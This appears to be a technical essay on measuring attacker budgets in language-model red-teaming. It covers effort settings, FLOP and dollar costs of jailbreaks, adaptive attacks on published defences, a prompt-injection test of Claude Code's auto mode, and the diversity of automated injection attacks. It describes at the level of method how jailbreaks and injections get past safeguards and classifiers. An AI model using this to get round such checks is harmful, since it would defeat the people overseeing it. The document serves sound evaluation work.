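Published tests often run their target models at different effort levels. Hoang and colleagues ran GPT-5 and the Claude models at low effort in their main comparison. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) set their targets to medium effort in *Climbing the Hill*. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* turned reasoning off for most models, but gave Gemini 3 Flash Preview a minimal budget because its reasoning cannot be fully disabled.

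A tester who doesn't choose a reasoning setting gets the interface's default, and a change in that default can alter the results even if the model weights and prompt stay the same. If the default for GPT-OSS-20B changed from low effort to medium, the ASR would fall from 91.2% to 6.9% by Hoang and colleagues' figures, and the tester might credit a new safety measure. Turning reasoning on by default for Qwen 3.6 would raise the ASR from 43.5% to 95.2%, which would look like an improvement in the attack.

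Safeguards can affect attack success even more than reasoning does. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* gives results from the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May 2026. With safeguards on, 0.5% of prompt injection attempts succeeded when the model used extended thinking, and none succeeded across 129 test environments when it did not. That difference is too small to show that thinking makes the agent less safe. Without safeguards, the success rate with thinking was 31.5%. Safeguards helped less in the earlier example of Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, where VentureBeat reported that they lowered the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

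Releases with the same model weights can have different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the two have identical weights but Fable has additional safeguards, and it states which release each test used. The safety instructions on Anthropic's chat website also improved the model's handling of harmful requests, so testing through the website may give a lower ASR than testing without them.

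For each set of results, testers should record:

- the exact model version, the interface and the dates of the test
- the effort setting by name, even if it was the default
- the token limit, temperature and system prompt
- the median number of reasoning tokens per response and their range
- the active filters and checking models, with any extra model calls they made

When providers do not disclose their safeguards, the record should list them as unknown. The dates at least let a later reader connect a change in results with a change in the service.

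### A grid of attacker and target budgets

Let $s(a,b)$ be the ASR when the attacker has budget $a$ and the target has budget $b$. An ordinary budget curve varies one budget and holds the other fixed, and its shape can depend heavily on the fixed value. Suppose, for example, that each attempt succeeds independently with probability 10% when the target uses low effort and 1% when it uses high effort.

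| Attempts | ASR at low effort | ASR at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 63% |

High effort lowers the ASR by 9 points for one attempt, 55 for ten and 37 for a hundred, so a tester who reported only one row could make the same defence look weak or strong. The full grid also shows that the attacker needs ten times as many attempts at high effort to reach a 10% success rate, which is hard to see from one curve.

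Zaremba and colleagues measured something similar with 40 human attackers, who did not know which of five reasoning levels they faced. The attackers found 20 successful prompts at each level, and the researchers then tested each prompt at the other four levels.

| Measure | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful prompt | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
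| Success rate of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Judging by the reused prompts, going beyond level 3 seems to add little protection, but people who could adapt needed more attempts at level 5 than at level 4. That gap may be chance, because with 20 successes per level, the average of 22.6 attempts has a standard error of roughly five. There is stronger evidence that level 5 is harder to attack than level 1.

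The target's budget in a grid should be its compute per response. In their tests with an attacker model, Zaremba and colleagues plotted the target's compute over a whole attack, which ended at the first success or after 25 attempts. If this is the total over all attempts, it rises whenever the attacker fails more often, even if the target uses the same compute on each attempt.

A grid need not take many more runs than a curve, because one run covers every number of attempts up to its limit and the tester only has to repeat it at each effort level. Yin and colleagues, for example, generated ten injections per test case. Against GPT-5.6-Terra at medium effort, they measured a success rate of 18.3% for single attempts and 45.0% for ten, and they give results for other effort levels in an appendix. If the tester developed the attack at only one level, its results at the others may understate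 what an attacker could achieve there. When retuning the attack at every level would take too much compute, the report should name the level used to develop it.

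## Choosing between calls, tokens, FLOPs, money and hours

Testers of language models can plot a budget curve in at least five units. The best choice depends on what the attacker is likely to run out of. Someone attacking a hosted model may lose their account long before running out of money, while someone who has downloaded the model can send as many requests as their hardware allows.

| Unit | What it leaves out | Attacker it suits |
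|---|---|---|
| Target calls | The length of each response and the work of other models | Someone whose provider limits or monitors requests |
| Tokens | The size of the model that processes them | Someone who pays a provider by the token |
| FLOPs | Labour and the risk of detection | Someone who runs downloaded models |
| Money | The risk of detection, and usually labour | Someone deciding which hosted model to attack |
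| Expert hours | The expert's skill, tools and earlier knowledge | A skilled person working by hand |

Counting tokens fixes the main problem with counting calls, which is that every call counts the same however long the target reasons. Providers bill by the token, so a tester can usually get the count even for a closed model. But a token takes about ten times as much computation in a 70-billion-parameter model as in a 7-billion-parameter one, and different developers' models split text into tokens differently. Token counts are therefore most useful for comparing attacks on the same target.

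### Counting FLOPs step by step

*Risk Under Pressure* converts token counts into FLOPs. For each token, a language model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. A forward pass (one run of the model over its text) therefore takes about $2NL$ FLOPs for a model with $N$ parameters and a text of $L$ tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model that writes 250 tokens uses about $4 \times 10^{12}$ FLOPs, or 4 TFLOPs.

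The compute for an attack step is the sum of the compute for each pass it needs. In the table, $T$ stands for the target, $J$ for the judge and $A$ for the attacker model, and $L_S$ is the combined length of the request and the suffix that GCG optimises.

| Attack | What happens in one step | FLOPs per step |
|---|---|---|
| JailBroken | A ready-made template, chosen at random, goes to the target, and the judge reads the response | $2N_TL_T + 2N_JL_J$ |
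| PAIR | The same, plus an attacker model that revises the prompt | $2N_TL_T + 2N_JL_J + 2N_AL_A$ |
| GCG | The same as JailBroken without the template, plus a gradient calculation and 128 trial changes to the suffix | $2N_TL_T + 2N_JL_J + 131 \times 2N_TL_S$ |

The 131 forward passes are 128 for the trial changes and the equivalent of three for the gradient. With an 8-billion-parameter target and a 100-token prompt, they take about 210 TFLOPs, roughly fifty times as much as generating the response.

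### Compute to 50% risk

The researchers tested ten models with 300 goals from two public test sets, and repeated each test ten times. An attack had up to ten steps per goal and stopped at its first success. For a limit of $\lambda$ steps, the risk $R(\lambda)$ is the share of goals on which the attack has succeeded, which is the same as ASR@k. $\bar C(\lambda)$ is the average compute per goal, including goals on which the attack failed. The risk-compute curve plots $R$ against $\bar C$ as the limit rises, and the compute to 50% risk is

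$$C_{0.5} = \min_\lambda \{\bar C(\lambda) : R(\lambda) \ge 0.5\}$$

The average budget per attack is lower than the budget per success because it averages over successes and failures. *TRACE* (2026) calculates the budget per success by dividing the average budget by the attack success rate (ASR), so at an ASR of 50% each success takes twice the average. Dividing the defended model's budget per success by the undefended model's gives a ratio with no unit. For example, if a defence cuts the ASR from 80% to 20% while the attacker's average budget rises from 10 calls to 25, the budget per success rises from 12.5 calls to 125, a ratio of 10. The ratio still depends on what the tester counted. If the defence also doubled the length of each call, the ratio in tokens would be 20.

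Tulu 3 is a family of open models with a version published after each stage of training: fine-tuning on example answers (SFT), training on preferences between answers (DPO) and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results (RLVR).

| Target | GCG, TFLOPs to 50% risk | PAIR, TFLOPs to 50% risk | JailBroken, TFLOPs to 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B, base model | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
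| Tulu3-8B, SFT | Not reached | Not reached | 52.4 |
| Tulu3-8B, DPO | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 |
| Tulu3-8B, RLVR | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

Against Tulu3-DPO, the gradient attack GCG needs nearly 13 times as much compute as the templates, though their attack success rates after ten steps differ much less (52% and 67%). The table also shows that the SFT version of Tulu 3 resisted all three attacks better than the versions from later stages of training.

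Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, which had extra safety training, resists PAIR and the templates somewhat better than the ordinary Qwen3-4B, but it resists GCG much less well. After ten steps, GCG's ASR was 67% against the safety-trained model and 36% against the ordinary one. The researchers attribute this to the safety training, which used attacks in natural language, whereas GCG finds odd strings of tokens unlike anything in that training. The improvement against PAIR also depends on the budget, because the full curves cross and the ordinary model is more robust at low compute.

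"Not reached" means only that ten steps were too few. GCG commonly runs for 500 steps, as in the comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined, so these entries give little evidence of what an attacker with the model's weights could do by running it for longer.

### A gap between the formula and the table

The published totals are lower than the formula allows. The paper gives mean lengths of 180 to 320 tokens for the target's response and 1,800 to 2,200 for the judge's input. With the paper's 8-billion-parameter judge and a target of the same size, one template step should take about 4 TFLOPs for the target and 32 for the judge, or 36 in total. Every attack takes at least one step, yet the table lists 9.2 TFLOPs to reach 50% risk on the Tulu3 base model.

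The researchers' entry for the template attack on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model must include some of the judge's compute, because the entry is 8.2 TFLOPs and ten responses from the model would take at most 3.2.

The paper's appendix explains part of the gap. The software cuts the request to 1,000 characters and the response to 1,500 before passing them to the judge. At about four characters per token, the judge's input, including its instructions, would be around 1,000 tokens, half the stated length. That reduces the template step to about 20 TFLOPs, still more than twice the published figure. The judge also ran at 4-bit precision, but this saves memory without changing the number of operations in the formula.

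The entry for GCG shows that the judge can't be the whole explanation. Even with an 80-token prompt, the 131 passes through the target take 168 TFLOPs, while the table lists 59.3 for the base model. At the stated mean lengths, one step should take 36 TFLOPs for the templates on the base model, 246 for GCG on the base model and 32 for the templates on the smallest Qwen model. The published entries are 9.2, 59.3 and 8.2, each about a quarter of the expected figure. A scaling factor applied to every entry would produce this pattern and leave comparisons within the table intact, but three entries aren't enough to prove it. Until someone finds the cause, the ratios between entries are safer to use than the totals, which aren't suitable for comparison with FLOP counts from other studies.

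### Whether the judge's work is the attacker's cost

By the formula, the judge accounts for 89% of the compute in a template step against an 8-billion-parameter target and 99% against the 0.5-billion-parameter model. A person attacking a model by hand does not need the judge, because they can read the response and see whether it is useful. An automated attack needs some check to determine when to stop, and the paper's version of PAIR also passes the judge's verdict to the attacker model. It makes sense to include in the attacker's budget any checks that guide the attack, and to list separately any judging that only produces the tester's score.

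The choice affects one of the paper's main findings. From the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the 7-billion-parameter one, the compute to 50% risk rises 20-fold for GCG but only 2.8-fold for the templates, and the researchers conclude that size protects mainly against attacks that use a lot of compute. But the judge is the same size in both tests, so including its compute obscures most of the growth in the target's own compute. Excluding the judge, at the stated lengths, gives increases of roughly 58-fold for GCG and 35-fold for the templates, so size still raises the compute for GCG more, but by a much smaller relative margin.

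All these amounts are small. A full test of 200 goals on one GPU took 3 to 10 hours for GCG and 30 to 60 minutes for the other attacks. That is one to three minutes per goal for GCG and 9 to 18 seconds for the others, too little time to deter anyone who already had the model's weights.

### One common unit or several

He and colleagues, who compared 11 attacks by target calls, object to FLOPs as the main budget for two reasons. First, the FLOPs used by a closed model are generally unavailable, so a tester has to estimate them. Second, computation can't replace access to the target. Two attacks with equal FLOPs may send very different numbers of requests to the provider, and an attacker can't undo a suspension by buying more processors.

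The case for a common unit is that counting calls leaves out too much computation. Between two responses, GCG does computation equivalent to 131 passes through the target, which a count of responses would omit. FLOPs put gradients, attacker models and target responses on one scale that does not depend on the hardware. *Risk Under Pressure* also argues that FLOPs convert into energy, processor time or dollars by a factor that depends on the hardware or contract, so rankings stay the same in those units. This is true when all the work runs on the same hardware, but it can fail when an attacker runs one model on its own hardware and pays a provider for another, because the price of a FLOP then differs between the two models.

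Each measure suits a different kind of attacker. FLOPs are a sound measure when the attacker holds the weights of every model involved, and target calls are better when the attacker must go through a provider to reach the target. Neither measure is complete, and He and colleagues acknowledge that counting calls leaves out tokens, API prices and the labour of writing templates by hand.

Testers can report several resources and the trade-off between them instead of choosing one. He et al. fix a success level, such as 60%, and plot each attack by the number of target calls and attacker calls it needs to reach it. They exclude an attack if another uses no more of either resource and less of at least one. The remaining attacks form the Pareto frontier, where using less of one resource means using more of the other.

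A reader who knows the price of each kind of call can then choose an attack from the frontier. At 60% on Llama-3.1-8B, ReNeLLM used one target call and 17.5 attacker calls per request. PAIR makes about one attacker call per target call, so its average of 7.1 attacker calls implies about 7 target calls. ReNeLLM therefore uses about six fewer target calls and ten more attacker calls than PAIR, so it is cheaper when a target call costs more than about 1.7 times as much as an attacker call.

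### The price of a reliable jailbreak

FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, tried to estimate the monetary cost of a universal jailbreak, meaning a way around a hosted model's safeguards that works on at least 75% of the requests in a domain. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four flagship models in June and July 2026 on requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive and cyber attacks.

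The researchers' toolkit combines 67 known techniques. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500. To save money, they first tried each combination on 8 requests per domain and dropped it if it failed on more than half. They tried the remaining combinations on 24 new requests, then ran those that again succeeded on at least half on the domain's full set of 72.

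| Target | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The average cost is the money spent on a model divided by the number of jailbreaks found. An attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimate what a careful attacker would spend before finding the first. This attacker screens each combination on 8 requests and confirms the survivors on about 103, enough to be statistically confident that a combination is reliable. The estimate is

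$$c\,\bigl[8 + s\,(103-8)\bigr] \times \frac{V}{W} \times r$$

where $c$ is the average price of one attempt, $s$ the share of combinations that pass the screen, $V$ the number of combinations tested and $W$ the number expected to pass both tests. The factor $r$ is 1 if the successful combinations are all different and rises if they are variations on the same idea.

The two measures rank the four models in the same order but rank domains differently. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, puts the price of breaking Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain at $24, the lowest of any domain for that model. By the second measure, the same domain costs $206, the highest of the four domains in which Grok broke. The correction for near-duplicates is a likely reason for the difference. If the attacker doesn't use the screen, the median cost across domains rises from $164 to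 $925 for Grok and from $393 to about $3,300 for Gemini.

The $14,200 figure, a lower bound, needs more caution. It relies on the rule that if none of $V$ random combinations works, the true share that work is probably below $3/V$. Under this formula, the bound should vary with each model's price per attempt and be much higher when every combination gets 103 tests instead of 8. But the report gives the same bound for every model and domain that did not break, with or without the screen. The figure is therefore best read as a common cut-off, not as a measured price for either Claude or GPT.

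### What the price includes

The price of an attempt is calculated from the target's token usage and API rates, and the total includes failed combinations and confirmation tests. It excludes the labour of collecting techniques and writing the software, because the attacker is assumed to already have FAR.AI's toolkit. FAR.AI warns in its announcement that the figures show how difficult it is to find an attack and should not be read as market prices.

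The expert's experience replaces most of the search, but the price doesn't include it. At the rates in the table, a random searcher would try about 16 combinations to find one that works on Grok and about 56 to find one that works on Gemini. Someone with the expert's judgement would need one or two for Grok and about two for Gemini.

The dollar figure also depends on API rates, which are unrelated to security. If a provider doubled its prices, the cost of breaking its model would double even though the safeguards were the same. A model that writes longer responses would also look more secure, because each attempt would cost more. Reports should therefore give the number of attempts and tokens along with the dollar figure.

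The researchers left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies because running them across so many combinations and requests would have cost too much. They note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The lower bound for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore applies to an attacker who uses fixed combinations from this toolkit, and an attacker with a better method might pay less.

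### Expert hours

Against well-defended models, the scarce resource may be a skilled person's time. Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute uses this measure in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's tests of leading models. He reports that the time his team needed to break a model's safeguards rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. The 

safeguards against biological misuse took about 5 hours to break, while those for other content took about 10 minutes.

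A 42-fold rise is hard to explain by chance, particularly because the team was gaining experience and should have become faster. But Davies calls the measure "pretty rough". An attack that takes experienced specialists seven hours could take a newcomer weeks, or someone who has read how the specialists did it a few minutes. A report that measures effort in hours should state how many people worked on the attack, what experience they had, which tools they used and what the developer told them about the safeguards. It should also include failed attempts, since averaging only the successes would make the model look easier to break.

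### One discovery, many uses

Hours and dollars usually measure what it takes to find an attack, which the attacker does only once. If discovery costs $D$ and each use costs $u$, the average cost over $m$ uses is $D/m + u$. At $D = \$14{,}200$, discovery adds only $1.42 to the cost of each use if the jailbreak is used 10,000 times.

How large $m$ can become depends on whether the developer can respond to the attack. The provider of a hosted model can block an attack after noticing it. *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's analysis of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, points out that a single fixed string can work unchanged across many requests and that nobody can patch copies people have already downloaded. The effort needed to find an attack therefore protects such a model only until someone publishes the attack.

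The price of discovering an attack is therefore weak evidence of how far it will spread. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a rating that covers spread more directly. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the rating is based on the capability a jailbreak gives the attacker, its scope and how easy it is to deploy.

### Why prices and skills date quickly

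In November 2026, FAR.AI's announcement still gave the July prices for the same four models. By then, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, had reports on the newer Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Astra. It gives the chance that a single attempt breaks a model, which for chemical misuse was 5.7% for Gemini and 1.4% for GPT. Nobody can convert these figures into FAR.AI's prices, because those prices are for universal jailbreaks.

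The price of an attack can go out of date even if the model does not change, because providers alter their rates and patch attacks that circulate widely. Timm and colleagues adapted public techniques instead of copying them because of this patching. The skill an attack requires falls when a method that took an expert hours to find becomes a template that anyone can run. A toolkit like FAR.AI's also replaces some expert hours with API charges, so a fall in expert hours may reflect better tools rather than weaker safeguards.

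Counts of calls and tokens stay useful after prices change. If a report gives them for each model involved, along with the date and the rates used, a later reader can work out the cost at new prices without repeating the attack. Hours can't be updated this way, so comparing old and new models by hours requires people of similar skill to attack both in the same period.

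## Checking that the attack used its budget well

Calls, FLOPs, dollars and hours measure how much of a budget attackers used, but not how well they used it. An attacker can use up a large budget on a method that had little chance of working against the target, and the low attack success rate then makes the target look secure. Researchers studying image classifiers ran into this problem in the 2010s and developed many of the checks that testers of language models now use.

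### How image tests state a budget

An image classifier assigns a label to a picture. Small, carefully chosen changes to the pixels can make it give the wrong label. The attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that makes the classifier's error as large as possible within a limit $\varepsilon$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(f(x+\delta),\,y)$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $y$ its correct label, $f$ the classifier and $L$ a measure of error. The perturbation size $\varepsilon$ limits how much the attacker may change the picture. A common choice lets each colour value change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

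Finding the best change is infeasible for most classifiers, so the usual attack searches for it in small steps. At each step, it calculates the gradient to find which direction of pixel changes raises the error fastest. It changes the pixels slightly in that direction and trims any change that exceeds the limit. The result depends on the starting point, so the attacker repeats the process from several random starts, and the attack succeeds if any of them does. With 100 steps and 10 restarts, it calculates 1,000 gradients per picture. An attacker who can't see inside the classifier sends it queries instead of calculating gradients. Reports usually give the perturbation size and either the number of steps and restarts or the number of queries.

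### Defences that only hid the gradient

Some defences made the gradient useless without making the classifier much harder to fool. They added a stage that blocked gradient calculation, or they randomised the image so that the gradient's direction changed each time. Giving the attack more steps did not help, because every step relied on a useless gradient.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on this effect. They broke six of these completely and one partly. They did so with fairly simple changes to the attack, either averaging the gradient over many random draws or replacing the blocked stage with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, write that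 a few principles of this kind were enough to break most defences of the period.

Carlini and colleagues turned the experience into a checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). Several of its items test whether the attack itself is working:

- Raise the number of steps until the success rate levels off. If doubling the steps still raises it, the attack had not finished.
- Raise the perturbation size until the attacker could replace the whole picture. The attack must now succeed, so if it fails, something is wrong with the attack.
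- Run an attack that uses no gradients. If it does better than the gradient attack, the gradient is probably misleading.

The first check carries over easily to language models, but the second does not. Schwinn and colleagues point out that automated attacks on language models could fail even with no limit on the prompt, so such a failure did not show that the test was faulty. A tester can instead run the attack on the target without its defence. If the attack often fails there too, it is too weak to be a good test of the defence.

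A flat curve also shows only that more of the same attack won't help much soon, and a different attack may still succeed. If a defense hides its gradients, a gradient-based attack's success rate can stay at zero from the first step to the last. A curve can also stay flat for a long time and then rise, as the cyclic attacker's did in Go.

### A small search and a larger one

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) shows how much an unfinished search can make a defence look stronger than it is. One of the targets was a retriever, a model that ranks passages by relevance to a search query. The attacker took an irrelevant passage and made small edits, such as swapping letters or duplicating words, until the passage ranked first. The ranking shows unambiguously whether the attack succeeded, so there is no judge whose errors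 could distort the result.

The attacker used beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best versions of a passage at each step and tries several new edits on each. The smaller search kept 8 versions, tried 8 edits on each and ran for at most 128 steps. The larger one kept 16, tried 16 edits on each and ran for at most 512. The larger search could test up to 131,072 versions, 16 times as many as the smaller one.

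| Retriever | ASR with the smaller search | ASR with the larger search |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 72.16% | 99.66% |
| Trained against this type of edit | 9.28% | 78.01% |

Training seems to remove nearly nine-tenths of the successful attacks with the smaller search, but only about a fifth with the larger one. The percentages match a test of 291 passages, in which successes against the trained retriever would have risen from 27 to 227, far too large an increase to be due to chance. The first column already gave reason to doubt the smaller search, which failed on more than a quarter of passages even when the retriever had no defence.

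The training did make the attack take more steps. With failures counted as 512 steps, the larger search averaged 263 steps against the trained retriever and 63 against the untrained one. Two search sizes are too few to show where the curve for the trained retriever would level off. The experiment also changed the search's width and length together, so it can't show which mattered more.

Changing the type of edit helped the attack more than enlarging the search did. A second attack replaced words with plausible alternatives proposed by a language model, and succeeded on 99.7% of passages against the same trained retriever, in 46 steps on average. A third used gradients to choose the replacements and succeeded on every passage in about 24 steps. A tester who spent the whole budget on random edits would not have found either of these attacks.

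### AutoAttack and RobustBench

In 2020, Croce and Hein published AutoAttack, which removes most of these choices from the tester. It combines four attacks on image classifiers. Two follow the gradient and adjust their step sizes automatically, one looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and one uses only queries. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. Croce and Hein ran the suite on more than 50 published classifiers. In all but one case, they measured lower accuracy under attack than the original paper had reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

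RobustBench is a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. It tests its entries with the same attacks on the same pictures at the same perturbation size, so a difference between two entries can't come from one team having attacked its own defence less vigorously. It is still the reference point for image classifiers. Schwinn and colleagues compared work on image classifiers and language models in 2025 and listed RobustBench's data sets and evaluation framework as standard, whereas the settings for language models vary from paper to paper.

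A fixed suite makes results comparable but somewhat less reliable. It can only exploit the kinds of weakness its designers had in mind, and a new defence may block all four attacks by accident, as the hidden gradients did. Developers can also tune a defence to the suite because they know which attacks it will face. RobustBench deals with part of this by excluding defences that randomise their output, run an optimisation while classifying or have gradients that are generally zero. It also records a lower figure when somebody finds a stronger attack on an entry.

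To find out whether a new defence works, a tester therefore also needs an adaptive attack, designed or tuned against that defence. An attack described as adaptive can still miss weaknesses. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 published defences whose developers had already tested them with adaptive attacks. The developers had usually stopped too early or attacked the wrong part of the defence.

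### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues argue that tests of language-model defences had fallen behind the tests of image-model defences a decade earlier. Developers mostly reused fixed lists of old attack prompts, or ran a general method such as GCG on a small budget without adapting the method to the defence. The team tested 12 published defences. For each one, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work from four kinds: gradient methods, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and human attacks.

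| Defence | How it works | ASR of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on example injections | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on example jailbreaks | 100% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | 71% |
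| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a public set of agent tasks, had success rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and a reported rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign. The team checked the new successes by hand to rule out attacks that had exploited the scoring without achieving their goal.

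These jumps combine two changes, because the new attacks adjusted to the target and also made far more attempts than a fixed list does. The MELON result comes closest to isolating the value of knowing how a defence works, since the same type of search went from 76% to 95% once the attacker had that knowledge. The table is also a poor ranking of defences, because the team tested each one on the tasks its own developers had used. PIGuard's 71% may reflect the difficulty of its tasks as well as a better filter.

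The automated search missed weaknesses that people found. On a selected subset of scenarios, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while participants in an online competition collectively succeeded every time. The competition had over 500 participants, and a scenario counted as broken if any of them broke it. Together they had a much larger budget of attempts and labour than the search, so the comparison doesn't show that a typical participant was better than the search.

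### Towards a standard attack for language models

In *Black-Box, Adaptive, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful, Applicable... Attacks Are All You Need*, Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) try to give language-model testers something like AutoAttack. Their method, IHO, trains an attacker model in cycles. The attacker proposes prompts, the target answers them, and a judge scores the answers for harmfulness. Training then makes the attacker more likely to produce prompts like those that scored well. IHO needs only the target's finished text, so it works on a whole pipeline, including filters that gradients can't pass through.

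Another version of the paper, *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026), calls the attack "adapting" because it adjusts itself using the target's responses, and reserves "adaptive" for an attack that a person designs against a particular defence. The distinction is useful in test reports because an adapting attack can run unchanged on many targets, which makes it suitable as a standard, but no one has studied the defence to look for its weak point.

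To compare IHO with older attacks, the researchers gave nearly all of them 512 target responses per goal. They ran PAIR with both its usual small budget and the full 512, so that readers can separate the effect of the method from that of its default budget. IHO was the strongest attack in most of their comparisons, both on goals used in training and on 40 others kept out of both training and tuning.

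The same judge provides IHO's training scores and its main results, so the attacker model could learn to raise the judge's scores without getting more harmful answers. The researchers therefore checked the results with a second judge and with people. The human ratings showed that automated judges can overstate an attack success rate by up to 213%, to more than three times the human figure, but IHO still clearly beat the strongest older attack.

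IHO is more likely than AutoAttack to miss a defence's weaknesses, because it is a single method and AutoAttack combines four. If IHO became a standard, developers would have a reason to train against it. Nasr and colleagues warn against using automated attacks as a target, because surviving them is necessary for robustness but far from sufficient.

### A zero for Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent. In its auto mode, the user no longer approves each action, and a classifier blocks actions that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a prompt-injection test that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

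Trajectory Labs withheld the scenarios from Anthropic, so Anthropic could not have prepared for them. But the testers had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the result measures how well attacks built for one model transfer to its successors. An attacker who could practise on Opus 5 might do better. Ten runs of one scenario also provide less evidence than ten different attacks, and zero successes in a finite test cannot show that the true rate is zero.

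The test provides even less evidence about auto mode itself. With auto mode off and no other safeguards, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts. Auto mode had almost nothing to block, so a useless classifier and an excellent one would have produced nearly the same result. An attack with a substantial success rate against the unguarded models could have revealed the difference.

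Later that month, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, by the security researcher Johann Rehberger (writing as wunderwuzzi, 2026), reported a targeted attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that succeeded in 60 to 80% of a small sample. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the main version succeeded in three of five runs, and two variants succeeded in three of five and four of five.

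The two sets of figures don't contradict each other. Willison (2026), a programmer who had publicised Rehberger's result, later accepted a reader's objection that it was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed instructions planted by the attacker. The attack exploited the agent's surroundings. It may fall outside what the commissioned test was meant to measure, although the harm to a user would be just as real. Anthropic also says in its announcement that auto mode does not eliminate risk.

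The 0% is an average over scenarios written in advance, while the 60 to 80% is how often one attack worked after somebody had found it, so neither figure can be substituted for the other. To judge how hard auto mode is to break, a reader would also need to know how many hours and failed attempts went into finding that attack.

### Thousands of attacks or a few repeated

The number of successful attacks, which test reports sometimes give as a sign of thoroughness, may be much less informative than it seems. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers ran two automated tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. They then retrained the model separately on each tool's successful attacks and tested both versions with three attacks that neither had seen.

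| Tool | Practice tasks broken | Successful attacks recorded | Worst result after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 19 of 40 tasks hijacked |
| RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 11 of 40 tasks hijacked |

PISmith found more attacks and broke more tasks, but training a model on its attacks produced the weaker defence. The researchers attribute this at least partly to repetition. Once a tool finds a trick that works, it tends to reuse it on task after task, so the model learns to resist many wordings of a few attacks.

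The difference of eight tasks could be partly due to chance, and simple attacks had already beaten the unprotected model on all 40 tasks. The two collections may also differ in ways other than variety. But the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups the researchers tried, and the image research gives a reason to expect it. Nasr and colleagues recall that training on a fixed set of weak attacks failed there as soon as the attacker adapted, and that only training that generated new attacks throughout produced meaningful robustness.

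Both tools had checks meant to force variety, but the checks measured differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that it satisfied its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. *AutoPI* (2026), which describes another automated attacker, notes that most earlier prompt-injection tools were built to maximise success and save queries, and did not treat variety as a goal to report.

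It is more informative to sort the successful attacks by technique and count the techniques. A raw count can still mislead if one technique dominates. Ecologists face the same problem when they count species, and one of their measures works here too. If technique $i$ accounts for a share $p_i$ of the successes, the effective number of techniques is

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

If 90% of 7,000 successes use one technique and two others account for 5% each, the effective number of techniques is about 1.2. This number depends on how finely the tester divides techniques, so the report should include the categories. Plotting the number of techniques found against the budget is also useful. By the researchers' own measure, both tools' collections added little that was new after the early part of training, and most of the later budget produced copies.

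### Signs of a badly spent budget

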